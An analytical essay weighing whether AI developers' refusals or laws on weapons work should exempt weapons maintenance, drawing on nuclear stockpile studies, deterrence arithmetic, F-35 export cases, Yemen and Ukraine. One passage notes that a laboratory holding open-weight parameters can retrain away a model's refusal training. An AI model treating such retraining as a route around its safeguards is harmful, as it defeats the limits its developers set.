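JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, has repeatedly studied the aging of warheads' plutonium cores, called pits. In 2006 it concluded that most types of primary, the first stage of a warhead, had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years" (Liang, 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*). The average pit is now about 43 years old, according to the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico's account of the latest findings, *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study*.

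JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009), which considered whole warheads, found no evidence that ageing and accumulated changes had made the deployed warheads harder to certify as fit for service. Continuing the existing kind of refurbishment could extend their lives by decades, with no expected loss of confidence. But JASON also warned that surveillance, the regular examination of warheads from the stockpile, was "becoming inadequate". It was concerned that the programme needed revising and that the workforce was losing expertise. AI might help with the loss of expertise, but an agency that examines too few warheads needs to start by examining more.

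JASON's next assessment, a 2019 letter that NNSA (2020) sent to Congress, was more cautious. JASON saw no impending problem but said the laboratories had not given plutonium ageing enough priority, and it urged the government to start making pits again as quickly as possible. Critics thought this went beyond the evidence, since the letter contained "zero new information on pit lifetimes", according to Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.'s Nuclear Arsenal*.

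The newest study, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), supports the calmer view, concluding that the plutonium appears to be "aging slowly". Scientists have seen some changes since 2010, but none that casts doubt on the weapons' present performance. The laboratories expect to finish updated assessments for each weapon by 2030.

None of this confidence seems to rest on AI, which JASON's public texts of 2009, 2019 and 2026 do not mention. The texts rely on data from old nuclear tests, new experiments on aged plutonium and physics simulations. Scientists compare a weapon's margin (how far it is expected to exceed the minimum it needs to work) with the uncertainty in that estimate. If the uncertainty grows as large as the margin, they can no longer be confident that the weapon will work.

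AI could reduce the uncertainty by speeding up simulations so that scientists could run many more. But it cannot easily fix the simulations' underlying weakness. The codes behind the current stockpile depend heavily on data from underground tests and cannot predict reliably outside the range of those data, according to the National Academies' *Role and Importance of Exascale and Post-Exascale Computing for Stockpile Stewardship*. GAO (2024) notes that today's pits are older than any in those tests. An AI model trained on the codes' results will reproduce their errors as well as their physics, so the laboratories still need experiments on old plutonium.

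The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) expected AI to "complement rather than replace" physics simulations, though AI has changed a great deal in the three years since. The laboratories' dependence on AI may grow, since NNSA (2025) listed plutonium ageing among the uses of Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer that runs OpenAI's models. For now, a refusal by AI developers would slow some research, but the United States could still judge its warheads.

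This research is also mostly about reliability. JASON defines a pit's lifetime by when ageing degrades the weapon's performance too much. A pit past that point might produce a smaller explosion than its designers intended, which would worry a military planner but does not by itself endanger the people who guard it. Someone who supports an exemption only to prevent accidents has little reason to include most studies of plutonium ageing in it.

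A better argument for exempting research on aging parts is that it can make new production harder to justify by showing that old parts are sound. Governments that do not know how long pits last may build new ones as a precaution. Scientific American credits JASON's first study with reducing the pressure for large-scale pit production for some years, and Liang suggests that the 2026 study may complicate the case for it again. Such research could equally show that old parts are failing, but the decision to replace them would then rest on evidence.

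### When safety requires a change

Some weapons are unsafe because of their original design, so finding faults and restoring the weapons to their approved configuration still leaves them unsafe.

The main example is the explosive that surrounds the pit and compresses it to start the nuclear reaction. If this explosive goes off in an accident, it can scatter plutonium across the surrounding area even without a nuclear explosion. Conventional high explosive can detonate in an impact at about 100 miles an hour. Scientists developed an "insensitive" explosive that needs an impact of at least 1,200 miles an hour. In 1990 only a quarter of the US stockpile had it.

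The safer explosive has a military cost. It holds about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it and becomes heavier and bulkier. In 1983 US officials considered it for the W88, a warhead for the Trident II submarine missile, which carries eight of them at full load. According to Drell and colleagues, the officials would have had to accept any one of these reductions in exchange:

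- a modest cut in the power of each warhead
- a cut of perhaps 10 percent in the missile's maximum range
- seven warheads on each missile instead of eight

The officials chose the conventional explosive because they wanted the full range and judged the safety gain minor, since submarines keep their missiles away from people. By 1990 the panel was less comfortable with that choice. The warheads sit around the missile's third-stage motor, whose fuel can also detonate, so an accident while loading a submarine might set off the motor and then the warheads. Changing the fuel in that stage would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4 percent.

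An exemption limited to work that changes nothing would let AI inspect the old explosive but not help replace it with a safer one. Anthropic's ban on modifying weapons, read literally, has a similar effect. This would be a strange result for a rule justified on safety grounds. Most of the weapons in the 1990 stockpile failed to meet modern safety criteria, and the panel concluded that they would have to be modified or retired.

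It would be better to forbid added capability than to forbid any change. A Trident II with a safer explosive and a shorter range would differ from the missile the Navy accepted, but it would not be more capable. That rule would allow many safety changes, though it would not settle every case. Drell and colleagues noted that if arms treaties reduced the number of warheads on each missile, a safer version could fly further than the existing one. It would then carry fewer warheads but have more targets within range, and whether that counts as added capability depends on how the rule measures it.

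The larger difficulty is that safety can justify almost any amount of redesign. The panel itself recommended retirements, improvements and new weapons, along with a competition to design warheads "as safe as physically possible". JASON found in 2009 that, with the technology then available, adding built-in safety and security features to missile warheads would require more extensive programmes, which would reuse nuclear components from other types of warhead or replace parts with modern designs. Kristensen and Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists warned that year that the government might end up replacing warheads if it accepted that a nuclear weapon must be "as safe as a coffee table". Safety also featured in the debate over banning nuclear tests.

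Kristensen and Oelrich have a good point, but it is not an argument against every safety change. A drafter can ask how much accident risk a proposed change removes and whether a smaller change, or a different way of handling the weapon, would remove as much. For example, taking the SRAM-A off alert bombers reduced the danger quickly and required no new warhead.

Changes meant to make a warhead more reliable could reduce confidence in it. In its 2019 letter, JASON noted that engineers could increase a warhead's margin by modifying its high explosive, but warned that this might move the weapon away from the designs that past nuclear tests had shown to work.

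### Objections

Critics can fairly say that other tools already do this work, since inspectors, thermometers, statistics and physics codes kept weapons reasonably safe before chatbots existed. This weakens the claim that refusing AI help is dangerous, but it gives no reason to refuse. If AI prevents even a few accidents at depots, that is a benefit, provided that it does not also help anyone build better weapons. The objection also supports one company's policy better than it supports a broad law, because a broad law could take away the specialised forecasting software too.

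Others would rather retire the weapons than maintain them. Retirement has made American nuclear weapons much safer, and *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a 1990s paper from the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, credits it with much of the progress on the Drell panel's concerns. The group regards further retirements and changes in deployment as the simplest ways to reduce the remaining danger. This is right if the owner is willing to retire a weapon, but an AI developer usually cannot make that choice, and somebody has to keep the weapon safe until the owner retires it. Dismantling a weapon is also skilled and dangerous work, so people who favour retirement have their own reason to want AI help with disposal.

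An error by the AI could also cause an accident, and the risk depends on whether the AI replaces human inspections or adds to them. Suppose ten shells in a store have dangerously decayed propellant. The depot's inspectors would find six of them, and a poor AI model would find only three. If the inspectors carry on as before, and the model's misses are unrelated to theirs, about three dangerous shells go undetected instead of four. If the manager cancels the inspections because the model is cheaper, seven go undetected.

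An exemption based on safety should therefore favour AI that adds a check over AI that removes one. Inspectors may grow careless once a model has classified a batch as sound, so even an added check needs supervision. The 1990 panel wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who say a weapon is safe, and a model's failure to find a fault does not meet that burden. JASON gave similar advice in 2026. It accepted new statistical analyses of plutonium but wanted the laboratories to document them thoroughly and submit them to rigorous review before using them in major decisions.

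The last objection is that a more reliable missile is more likely to kill the people its owner aims it at, so a developer that wants no part in that has no safety reason to make it more reliable. The developer can help find out why the propellant is unstable and still refuse to find out why the guidance fails. Supporters can answer that unreliable weapons harm bystanders when they stray or fail to explode. That is true of some faults, and fixing those faults counts as safety work. But not every repair protects bystanders, and a weapon that stays in storage because nobody trusts it harms very few of them.

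### Which tasks the argument covers

The argument is strongest for work that makes accidents less likely without giving the weapon new capabilities. This includes checking ammunition for decay, monitoring storage temperatures, improving handling procedures, planning for leaks and fires, and taking weapons apart. Evidence from depots suggests that the routine measures, especially handling and storage, matter more than fault prediction.

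The case for an exemption also covers repairs that remove a hazard and changes that make a weapon safer without making it more capable. Those changes need closer review than inspections do, because an engineer who designs a safer explosive or a new warhead part learns things she could use in a more capable weapon. An entirely new warhead needs a separate justification, even if it would be safer than the old one.

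The safety argument does not cover work that affects only reliability. This includes most research on how aged plutonium performs, and work on the engineer's battery if its only fault is that it is flat. She may still have a good reason to ask an AI model for help, but it would have to rest on the missile's purpose of deterring an enemy or defending an ally.

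## The case from deterrence stability

The second argument for an exemption is that upkeep helps deter attack. A state deters its rivals by convincing them that its weapons would work, and its own leaders have to believe it too. Flat batteries in the depot engineer's missiles endanger nobody at the depot, but an enemy who found out about them might be less afraid to attack. Suppose AI developers refuse to help one state with upkeep while its rival gets help elsewhere. The first state gradually loses confidence in its weapons. Its officials may then want to explode warheads to check them, design new ones, or build more to allow for duds, so a rule meant to limit weapons work would end up causing more of it.

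Officials and scholars worked out each part of this argument before modern AI existed, mostly in disputes over whether to ban nuclear tests. The analogy to an AI developer's refusal is slightly strained, because no other supplier can sell what a test ban takes away.

"Stability" is often used loosely in these disputes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), the US government's 2010 review of nuclear policy used the word and its variants 49 times without defining it. Most of those uses were in discussions of incentives to strike first, which are the concern here.

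### What the test-ban debate showed about confidence

The argument's first step, that deterrence depends on reliable weapons, was the official American view in the 1980s. Barker (1983), in *Debate on a comprehensive nuclear weapons test ban*, urged the United States to reconsider its commitment to a ban so that it could keep a reliable deterrent able to survive a Soviet attack. Even some supporters of tight limits accepted part of this view. Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel (1987), in *A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible*, defended a scheme that allowed about one test a year of up to 15 kilotons to check the stockpile.

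Mackubin Owens, a former congressional and Energy Department aide, gives the fullest version of the other steps. In *U.S. Nuclear Testing* (1987), he argued that without tests American warheads would decay faster than Soviet ones. American designers had made theirs small and tailored each to its missile, with little nuclear material to spare, while the Soviet Union had bigger missiles, which could carry cruder, heavier warheads. Owens predicted that as reliability fell, American planners would aim more warheads at each target and return to more powerful ones, reversing a decline in both numbers and power that had begun in the early 1960s.

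After President Clinton announced in August 1995 that the United States would permanently stop nuclear testing, the Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* called the decision a commitment to "unilateral nuclear disarmament". Three decades later, the country still has roughly 4,000 warheads. George Miller of Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, writes in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that the United States has retained confidence in its stockpile since its last explosive test in 1992. A physicist at the same laboratory had already concluded that high confidence in the existing stockpile was justified (Kidder 1987).

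So the United States lost nuclear testing, a far more important tool than a chatbot, and confidence in its arsenal did not collapse as predicted. Supporters of an exemption can reply that other tools filled the gap. In a passage that the Acronym Institute reproduces, a National Academies panel judged in 2002 that the country could keep its confidence without tests, but only if the weapons complex had adequate resources and used them properly. If AI becomes one of those resources, taking it away would matter more than it would now.

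In *Reasons for Nuclear Testing*, the arms-control scholar Steve Fetter (1992) distinguished the reliability of warheads from the confidence that the people responsible for them have in that reliability. Deterrence depends on this confidence, and leaders could trust warheads that would fail or lose faith in warheads that are sound.

An AI developer's refusal to help maintain a state's nuclear weapons would affect rivals' beliefs about those weapons differently from the beliefs of the state's own officials. A rival's leaders decide whether to attack partly on what they believe about the other side's weapons, but they can see very little of what happens inside its laboratories. They would probably not notice that the laboratories had a worse model for studying old plutonium. The state's own officials would notice, and they could ask for new tests or more warheads. A refusal is therefore more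 likely to affect stability by starting a domestic dispute over tests and warheads than by encouraging a rival to attack.

Those officials would also have other remedies, and Fetter listed several that need no explosive tests. Engineers can remake a warhead to its original specifications, or fit a missile with a different warhead that is already in the stockpile. A state could also have designed and tested a few very sturdy warheads in advance, as insurance.

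### The silo arithmetic

Some supporters of a test ban welcomed a loss of confidence in warhead reliability. They reasoned that a state planning a first strike needs nearly all of its warheads to work, while a state that plans only to retaliate can tolerate many failures. Doubt would therefore discourage attackers more than defenders. Fetter described this argument without endorsing it.

Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 400 missile silos, and every warhead that works destroys its target. A silo survives only if both warheads fail. If each warhead works 90 percent of the time, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, and 4 silos survive. At 70 percent, the chance is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, and 36 survive. Suppose the defender also has 200 warheads hidden elsewhere, perhaps on submarines. The same drop in reliability reduces the number of those that work from 180 to 140.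 It therefore multiplies the number of surviving silos by nine but cuts the number of working hidden warheads by less than a quarter.

The surviving silos can fire back too. If each holds a missile with one warhead, the defender's total retaliation depends on both sides' reliability:

| Attacker's reliability | Defender's reliability | Silos that survive | Warheads that work in retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
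| 90% | 90% | 4 | 184 |
| 70% | 70% | 36 | 165 |
| 90% | 70% | 4 | 143 |
| 70% | 90% | 36 | 212 |

When both sides' weapons decay together, retaliation falls by only a tenth. Supporters of an exemption worry about the third row, where only the defender's weapons have decayed. The defender then loses more than a fifth of its retaliation and gets no benefit from failures in the attacker's weapons. So the test-ban supporters' reasoning doesn't fully cover a refusal that affects only one side. Still, it is hard to imagine a leader who would be deterred by 184 nuclear warheads but not by 143.

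Owens thought decay could favour the attacker even when it affected both sides. He cited Donald Kerr, a former Energy Department official, who had testified that below a certain level of reliability the attacker gains because it has less to fear from retaliation. In this example, reliability would have to be very low for that to happen. At 50 percent reliability on both sides, 100 silos survive and about 150 warheads still work in retaliation. The example leaves out attacks on command centres and submarine bases, which might change that result.

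It also makes attacking silos look too easy. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* describes simulated Russian attacks on the 400 American silos. The smallest attack left about 205 missiles. The largest used nearly 1,400 warheads, three or four per silo, and still left about 102. The United States would also have had around 1,000 warheads on submarine missiles, five times the hidden force in the example.

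Still, Fetter was right to call it "politically unwise" to rely on doubt. Few generals will accept that they are better off distrusting their own weapons. They are more likely to do what Owens predicted and add warheads. An attacker whose warheads are 70 percent reliable can again leave only 3 or 4 silos intact by aiming four warheads at each instead of two. The benefit of doubt would then disappear, and arsenals would be larger because the attack takes 1,600 warheads instead of 800.

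The table also shows a risk of exempting upkeep. If AI raised one side's reliability from 70 to 90 percent and left its rival's at 70, the rival would expect to keep 4 silos after an attack instead of 36. To the rival, an exemption for the other side would look like the one-sided decay that the exemption was supposed to prevent. The effect would be worse if the work went beyond upkeep, as it did when a new fuze made the US Navy's W76 warhead better at destroying silos.

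### Faults that warheads share

All of this assumes that warheads fail independently of one another. Under that assumption, a defender with 200 warheads, each 70 percent reliable, can expect about 140 to work, and the chance that fewer than 120 work is roughly one in a thousand.

Suppose "70 percent" means a 30 percent chance that a hidden fault disables every warhead of that type, and otherwise they all work. The average is still 140, but the defender has a 30 percent chance of being unable to retaliate at all. An attacker with such warheads would also be taking a gamble, because aiming a second warhead at a silo doesn't help if both fail together. The dangerous case is a shared fault on one side only. If the attacker's weapons are sound and a spy reports that the defender's are duds, the attacker can strike without fearing retaliation, however many warheads the defender has.

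Faults have affected whole types of warhead. Owens counted reliability problems in more than a third of the designs that entered the US stockpile after 1958. Two of his examples, the W47 and the W68, were warheads for submarine missiles, the force meant to survive and retaliate. Fetter looked at much the same history and was less alarmed, because two-thirds of the problems were design errors, all of which engineers found and resolved within four years of first production. Today's old warheads are long past that age, but parts made from the same materials in the same years could wear out together.

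The usual protection against the failure of one type of warhead is to keep more than one type. If the defender's 200 warheads are split evenly between two types and one type fails completely, about 90 of the other 100 still work at 90 percent reliability. Fetter noted that the Trident II submarine missile would carry two very different warheads, so that the Navy could rely more on one if it lost confidence in the other.

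The stability argument for AI upkeep is strongest for faults shared by a whole type of warhead. A model that compares thousands of inspection records might spot such a fault before it disables the type, which would do far more for deterrence than raising average reliability by a few points. But if the laboratories used one model to assess every type, an error in the model could hide a problem in several types at once or make officials doubt weapons that are sound. Separate teams with separate methods would reduce that risk.

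### Whether a refusal changes what a state can do

The asymmetry claim holds only if a refusal leaves one side with less capability. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a single developer refusing the United States mostly wouldn't have that effect.

The government has several AI suppliers. In 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In 2026, the year of its dispute with Anthropic, it signed an agreement with OpenAI. A depot could switch suppliers in the same way, and Los Alamos already uses OpenAI's models.

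A state can also use an AI model without the supplier's permission. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so a laboratory can copy a model onto its own classified computers, where nobody outside can switch it off. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released such a model in January 2025, and OpenAI released some in August. A licence may forbid weapons work, but a government that wants its missiles repaired is unlikely to give that much weight. The model may also have been trained to refuse such work, but a laboratory with the parameters can retrain it.

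Weapons laboratories and contractors also build their own tools. The specialised Los Alamos model is probably more useful than a general chatbot for predicting how materials break.

A refusal could still hinder upkeep somewhat. The substitute model might be worse at explaining old code or reading test reports, and moving a classified project from one model to another takes time. The effect depends on how far the best model is ahead of the next one available, and there seems to be no public measurement of how that gap affects upkeep. For warheads, a year's delay probably matters little, because JASON found that their plutonium ages slowly.

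The situation would be different if every leading developer refused, or if a law also bound the government's laboratories. Such a law could take away the laboratories' in-house tools, while Russia and China would have no obligation to pass a matching one. This is the most serious form of the asymmetry, and it supports an exemption in a national law much more than in one company's policy, although legislators are unlikely to overlook their own country's arsenal anyway. An international agreement that bound all sides equally would, if everyone complied, move them towards the second row of the table, where retaliation hardly changes.

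If a refusal changes so little, it also does little to restrain the arms race. A developer may still refuse because it does not want to take part in weapons work, but then neither side should claim that the choice has much effect on the nuclear balance.

### The arms-control setting in late 2026

Any loss of confidence now would come at a bad time because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had restricted each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Aiming four warheads at each of 400 silos, as in the example above, would take 1,600 warheads, more than the treaty allowed.

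The treaty had been weakening for years. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but President Trump ignored the offer because he wanted a new treaty that included China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms-control chief, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026" (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026).

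Talks have gone slowly since then. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that they should have begun "yesterday", DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi of China met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no negotiations on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way reductions, saying its arsenal is much smaller. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* adds that there is still no agreed successor to New START that would include China.

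In October 2025 Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and that it already does so in many ways short of a nuclear explosion. Some people took the order to mean explosive tests, and others took it to mean missile tests. Later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle which he meant.

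On 30 September 2026 the US government set off a large underground explosion in Nevada, which NNSA (2026) describes as a chemical experiment to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. The explosion imitated a nuclear test in a large cavity, which muffles the shock. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links it to American allegations that China tests in secret this way. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* noted afterwards that Washington had still not made clear whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

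These events weaken one step in the argument for an exemption. The pressure for tests and bigger arsenals in 2026 comes mainly from what rivals are doing or are alleged to be doing. Trump's stated reason for testing was equality with other countries. Vipin Narang and Pranay Vaddi, two former Biden administration officials, have called for "more, different, and better nuclear capabilities" on the grounds that the United States must now deter several great powers at once and protect its allies from them (quoted in Albessard 2026). None of the three blamed decaying warheads. An exemption for upkeep would not reduce that pressure.

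The same events give supporters of an exemption a better argument than warhead decay. Specialists interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) say that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States has an unusual amount to lose from a new round because it can already draw on more than 1,000 past tests. AI-assisted simulation might let officials answer doubts about old warheads without an explosion, which would have some value for stability. It would not stop a president who wanted tests for political reasons, but it would remove a technical excuse for them.

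However, better simulation could also make new kinds of warhead possible. Fetter wrote in 1992 that nearly everyone agreed a test ban would prevent them. If AI made simulations good enough to certify a new design without a test, a ban would no longer do so. The stability argument therefore supports AI work that checks whether existing warheads remain as designed, but not using the same simulations for new ones.

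### Conventional forces

Most of the weapons that an exemption would cover are conventional, and a conventional force needs far more working weapons to deter than a nuclear force does. A few dozen nuclear warheads can do unacceptable damage, so a nuclear force can lose a third of its weapons and still deter. A conventional force deters by being able to stop an invasion, which takes a large number of aircraft, guns and missiles that work in the first weeks. A new fighter takes years to order and build, so the early fighting depends on the weapons that are fit for use on the first day.

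The attacker also chooses when to strike, so it can prepare its aircraft in advance. Imagine two air forces with 100 fighters each, of which 50 are normally available. The attacker can fly less and stock up on parts for some months until 75 are ready, while the defender, taken by surprise, still has 50. If better upkeep had raised the defender's normal availability to 65, the attacker would have lost most of its advantage in numbers and might have reconsidered. Low availability therefore harms a conventional defender more than an attacker, the reverse of what the silo example suggests for nuclear weapons.

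On this view, the depot engineer's batteries matter more than they would on a nuclear missile. If one bad batch has disabled a fifth of her missiles, the force is short of missiles in the weeks when it needs them most. The F-35's poor availability shows how much room for improvement there can be.

However, AI would help only where a fault or a missing part keeps a weapon out of service. It cannot make up for the Pentagon's shortage of people to fit parts. Better upkeep also helps aggressors, since a country planning an invasion needs working tanks. For conventional weapons, the effect on stability therefore depends on who receives the help. A developer that wants to strengthen deterrence would have to judge which states are likely to attack and which are likely to defend, and it could not determine this from any definition of upkeep.

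## The case from harm to allies

A rule on AI and weapons can hurt people it was never meant to restrict. Supporters of an exemption worry about allies who use the same equipment and draw on the same spare parts, allies who have few weapons and depend on someone else's, and soldiers who rely on an AI tool that then refuses to finish a job. These harms have different causes, and exempting upkeep would do more to prevent some than others.

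Suppose a neighbouring country owns the same missile as the depot engineer's army and sends her the missiles' batteries for testing. If she can't use AI to find out why the batteries fail, the neighbour's missiles may stay out of service along with her own army's.

### Allies who share equipment

The best-documented case involves British aircraft parts rather than AI. On 2 September 2024 the UK government suspended licences to export arms that Israel might use in Gaza. Ministers had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with international humanitarian law, the law that limits how armies fight, and that there was a clear risk of Israel using British equipment in serious violations. But they exempted parts for the F-35 fighter unless the parts were identifiably going to Israel.

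*The King (on the application of Al-Haq)* (Males and Steyn, 2025), the High Court judgment on this exemption, sets out the government's reasons. Eight partner nations build and maintain the F-35 together. Britain supplies more parts than any partner except the United States, and it is the only source of many parts the aircraft needs to fly. British parts go to assembly lines in three countries or into a Global Spares Pool. Israel is a customer rather than a partner, but it can draw on the pool, and officials generally cannot tell which air force will receive a given part.

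The Defence Secretary therefore advised that Britain could not withhold parts from Israel without affecting the whole programme. Even a brief interruption in supply to everyone, he said, would have "a profound impact on international peace and security". The government considered asking its partners to stop supplying Israel but concluded they would not agree. The judges found that conclusion rational, but they heard some of the evidence in secret, so outsiders cannot check it.

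Critics replied that the exemption removed most of the suspension's effect. Caabu (2025), a British group that campaigns on Middle East policy, complained that the government had suspended 29 licences but kept supplying parts for the F-35, which the High Court ranked among the most capable aircraft of its type in the world. Al-Haq, the Palestinian human rights organisation that brought the case, also argued that ministers had described in detail what might happen if Britain stopped supplying parts, but had not tried to assess how grave the violations might be if it continued.

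A good objection to any exemption based on harm to allies is that allied governments will explain at length what they stand to lose, while the people being bombed usually have no one to represent them in the discussion.

The British exemption also covered parts for new F-35s, because they come from the same suppliers as spares, under the same programme. The spares mattered more at first, since a new F-35 takes about three years to build, but the decision is still an imperfect precedent for exempting upkeep alone.

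On 30 June 2025 the High Court refused Al-Haq permission to bring its claim. The judges stressed that Al-Haq had not disputed the F-35's importance to British security, and that the ministers who called the exemption vital are accountable to Parliament. In the judges' view, the government had chosen to stay in the F-35 programme, knowing that some British parts would reach Israel, rather than to keep supplying Israel as such.

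Al-Haq tried to appeal, and the judges refused permission again on 12 November 2025. The Court of Appeal explained in *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025) that the minister had never claimed to be applying Britain's export criteria when he made the exemption. He had openly departed from them, so two of Al-Haq's three grounds failed. The courts upheld his freedom to make an exception but did not find that the exception was wise. An AI developer could still learn from his method, because announcing an exception is more honest than stretching the meaning of "upkeep" to cover whatever an ally needs.

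Dutch judges were stricter at first. In February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague ordered the Netherlands to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel because it saw a clear risk of serious violations. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the lower court should have left that assessment to the government. It gave ministers six weeks to reconsider the licence and kept the ban in place meanwhile. The Dutch and British positions were closer than this suggests, because the Dutch order applied to parts with Israel as their final destination, and the British exemption did not cover those parts either. Both countries found it hard to deal with parts whose destination was unknown.

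AI developers seldom face that problem. An ejection seat in a warehouse could go to any air force, but a developer generally knows whose account a request comes from and can refuse one customer while serving the rest. Britain is also the only source of some F-35 parts, whereas no developer is the only source of help with maintenance. The British reasoning applies best to an AI tool that serves a whole shared fleet. A forecast of how many fuel pumps the spares pool will need next year helps every country that draws on the pool, and a developer that withdrew it to avoid helping one of them would deprive the others of it too.

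### Allies who rely on protection

Some allies don't own the weapons that protect them. Iceland has no air force, and Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have no fighter jets, so other NATO members patrol their skies. In his advice, the British Defence Secretary listed these patrols, from Iceland to the Baltic and the Black Sea, among the F-35's tasks. He warned that without enough F-35s, NATO would struggle to control the air in a war, leading to a long ground campaign with many more casualties.

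Poor upkeep could harm allies that rely on another country's jets before it harms the country that owns them. Suppose an air force wants four fighters ready at a Baltic base at all times. It has to assign eight if half its fleet is available, but only about six if better maintenance raises availability to 65 percent. An air force that is short of jets will probably cover its own territory first and send fewer abroad, and the protected country can object but can't prevent it.

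Harm to allies is a real reason to let AI help maintain the jets that protect them, but it is easy to exaggerate. A restriction harms an ally only if AI would have kept noticeably more jets flying, and a shortage of mechanics may prevent that. It is also unclear which weapons the argument covers. F-35s that patrol the Baltic one year may bomb targets in the Middle East the next, and a government with many allies could describe nearly its whole arsenal as protecting one of them. For nuclear guarantees, the argument is only as strong as the argument from deterrence.

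### When upkeep sustains an ally's attacks

Keeping an ally's weapons in service also supports whatever the ally does with them. In 2015 a Saudi-led coalition, whose other main member was the United Arab Emirates, began fighting Houthi forces in Yemen. The United Nations estimated that the coalition had carried out about 23,000 airstrikes by August 2021, killing or injuring more than 18,000 civilians.

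The United States supported the coalition throughout. GAO's *State and DOD Need Better Information on Civilian Impacts* (2022) counted $54.2 billion in agreements to sell arms and services to the two countries from fiscal years 2015 to 2021. Missiles made up 34 percent of that value, and equipment maintenance was second at 14 percent, or roughly $7.6 billion. The maintenance figure understates the value of upkeep because GAO counted many spare parts with the equipment they were for.

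In February 2021 President Biden announced that the United States would end its support for "offensive operations" in Yemen, including relevant arms sales. Just Security's *Assessing Civilian Casualties Linked to U.S.-Made Weapons in Yemen* reports that the government continued to provide "defensive" support, including maintenance. But State Department officials told GAO that they had "no specific definitions" of offensive and defensive weapons to guide sales to Saudi Arabia, according to The Independent's *Flying blind*.

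A definition would have helped with some weapons. Anti-aircraft missiles are defensive on most views, and bombs are not. But a fighter can shoot down a drone headed for Riyadh one day and bomb Sanaa the next, and the mechanic who overhauls its engine has contributed to both flights. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, made a similar complaint in *The Yemen War in Numbers*, which listed contracts for spare parts and maintenance among the support that it said Washington wrongly called defensive.

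Washington did end one kind of support, in-flight refuelling of coalition aircraft. Refuelling is easier to separate from other support because a tanker supports a particular flight, while an engine overhaul supports every flight until the next overhaul.

The monitoring was as poor as the definitions. GAO found that the US government had indications that strikes with American equipment had harmed civilians, yet neither the Pentagon nor the State Department could show it any report or investigation of possible misuse by either country over the seven years. Pentagon officials said they had no guidance on how to report such incidents. American officials do visit storage sites every year to check them and count the most sensitive items, such as certain missiles. These visits can reveal that a missile is missing, but they don't show what the fired missiles hit.

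Even these checks do not cover all upkeep, because the law that requires them does not apply to supplies and services that armed forces exchange under logistics agreements, which can include spare parts and repairs. The gap was small in this case, since these agreements came to $379 million and most of what the Pentagon recorded under them was flight services such as refuelling. But it shows how upkeep can fall outside a monitoring scheme designed for weapons.

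Supporters of continued help can point out that it came with advice on sparing civilians, including regular seminars that American officers ran for the Saudi air force on targeting and civilian casualties. The advice may have saved lives, but GAO found that the Pentagon had not fully measured whether it did.

An AI developer would know less than the Pentagon about how allies use their weapons. It has no officers in Riyadh, and American officials told GAO that even their own advisers could not see the vast majority of Saudi operations. A developer that exempted upkeep for allies in general would be helping air campaigns that it could neither see nor influence.

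Ukraine is the strongest example in favor of an exemption. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Western governments gave Ukraine howitzers and tanks that its mechanics had never worked on, and heavy firing soon wore out many of the guns. Germany and its partners set up repair workshops in Slovakia, Lithuania and Poland. American technicians in Poland also guided Ukrainian crews through repairs by video and text message, with help from interpreters. An AI model could now do some of that work, because it can explain a German manual in Ukrainian at any hour to a crew whose gun has jammed. A rule against this would hurt people defending their own country without stopping Russia from repairing its guns.

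Maintaining weapons is much the same work in Ukraine and Saudi Arabia, so anyone who wants to help one and not the other has to choose between recipients and be willing to reconsider when a recipient's conduct changes. The British government had to reconsider its arms exports to Israel in 2024. In June its officials still judged Israel to be committed to the laws of war. They changed that assessment in July, and at the end of August the Foreign Secretary advised suspending export licences.

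### A supplier that may refuse

The remaining worry is that armed forces will come to depend on an AI tool and then find that it won't do what they ask. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the main test of this so far. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

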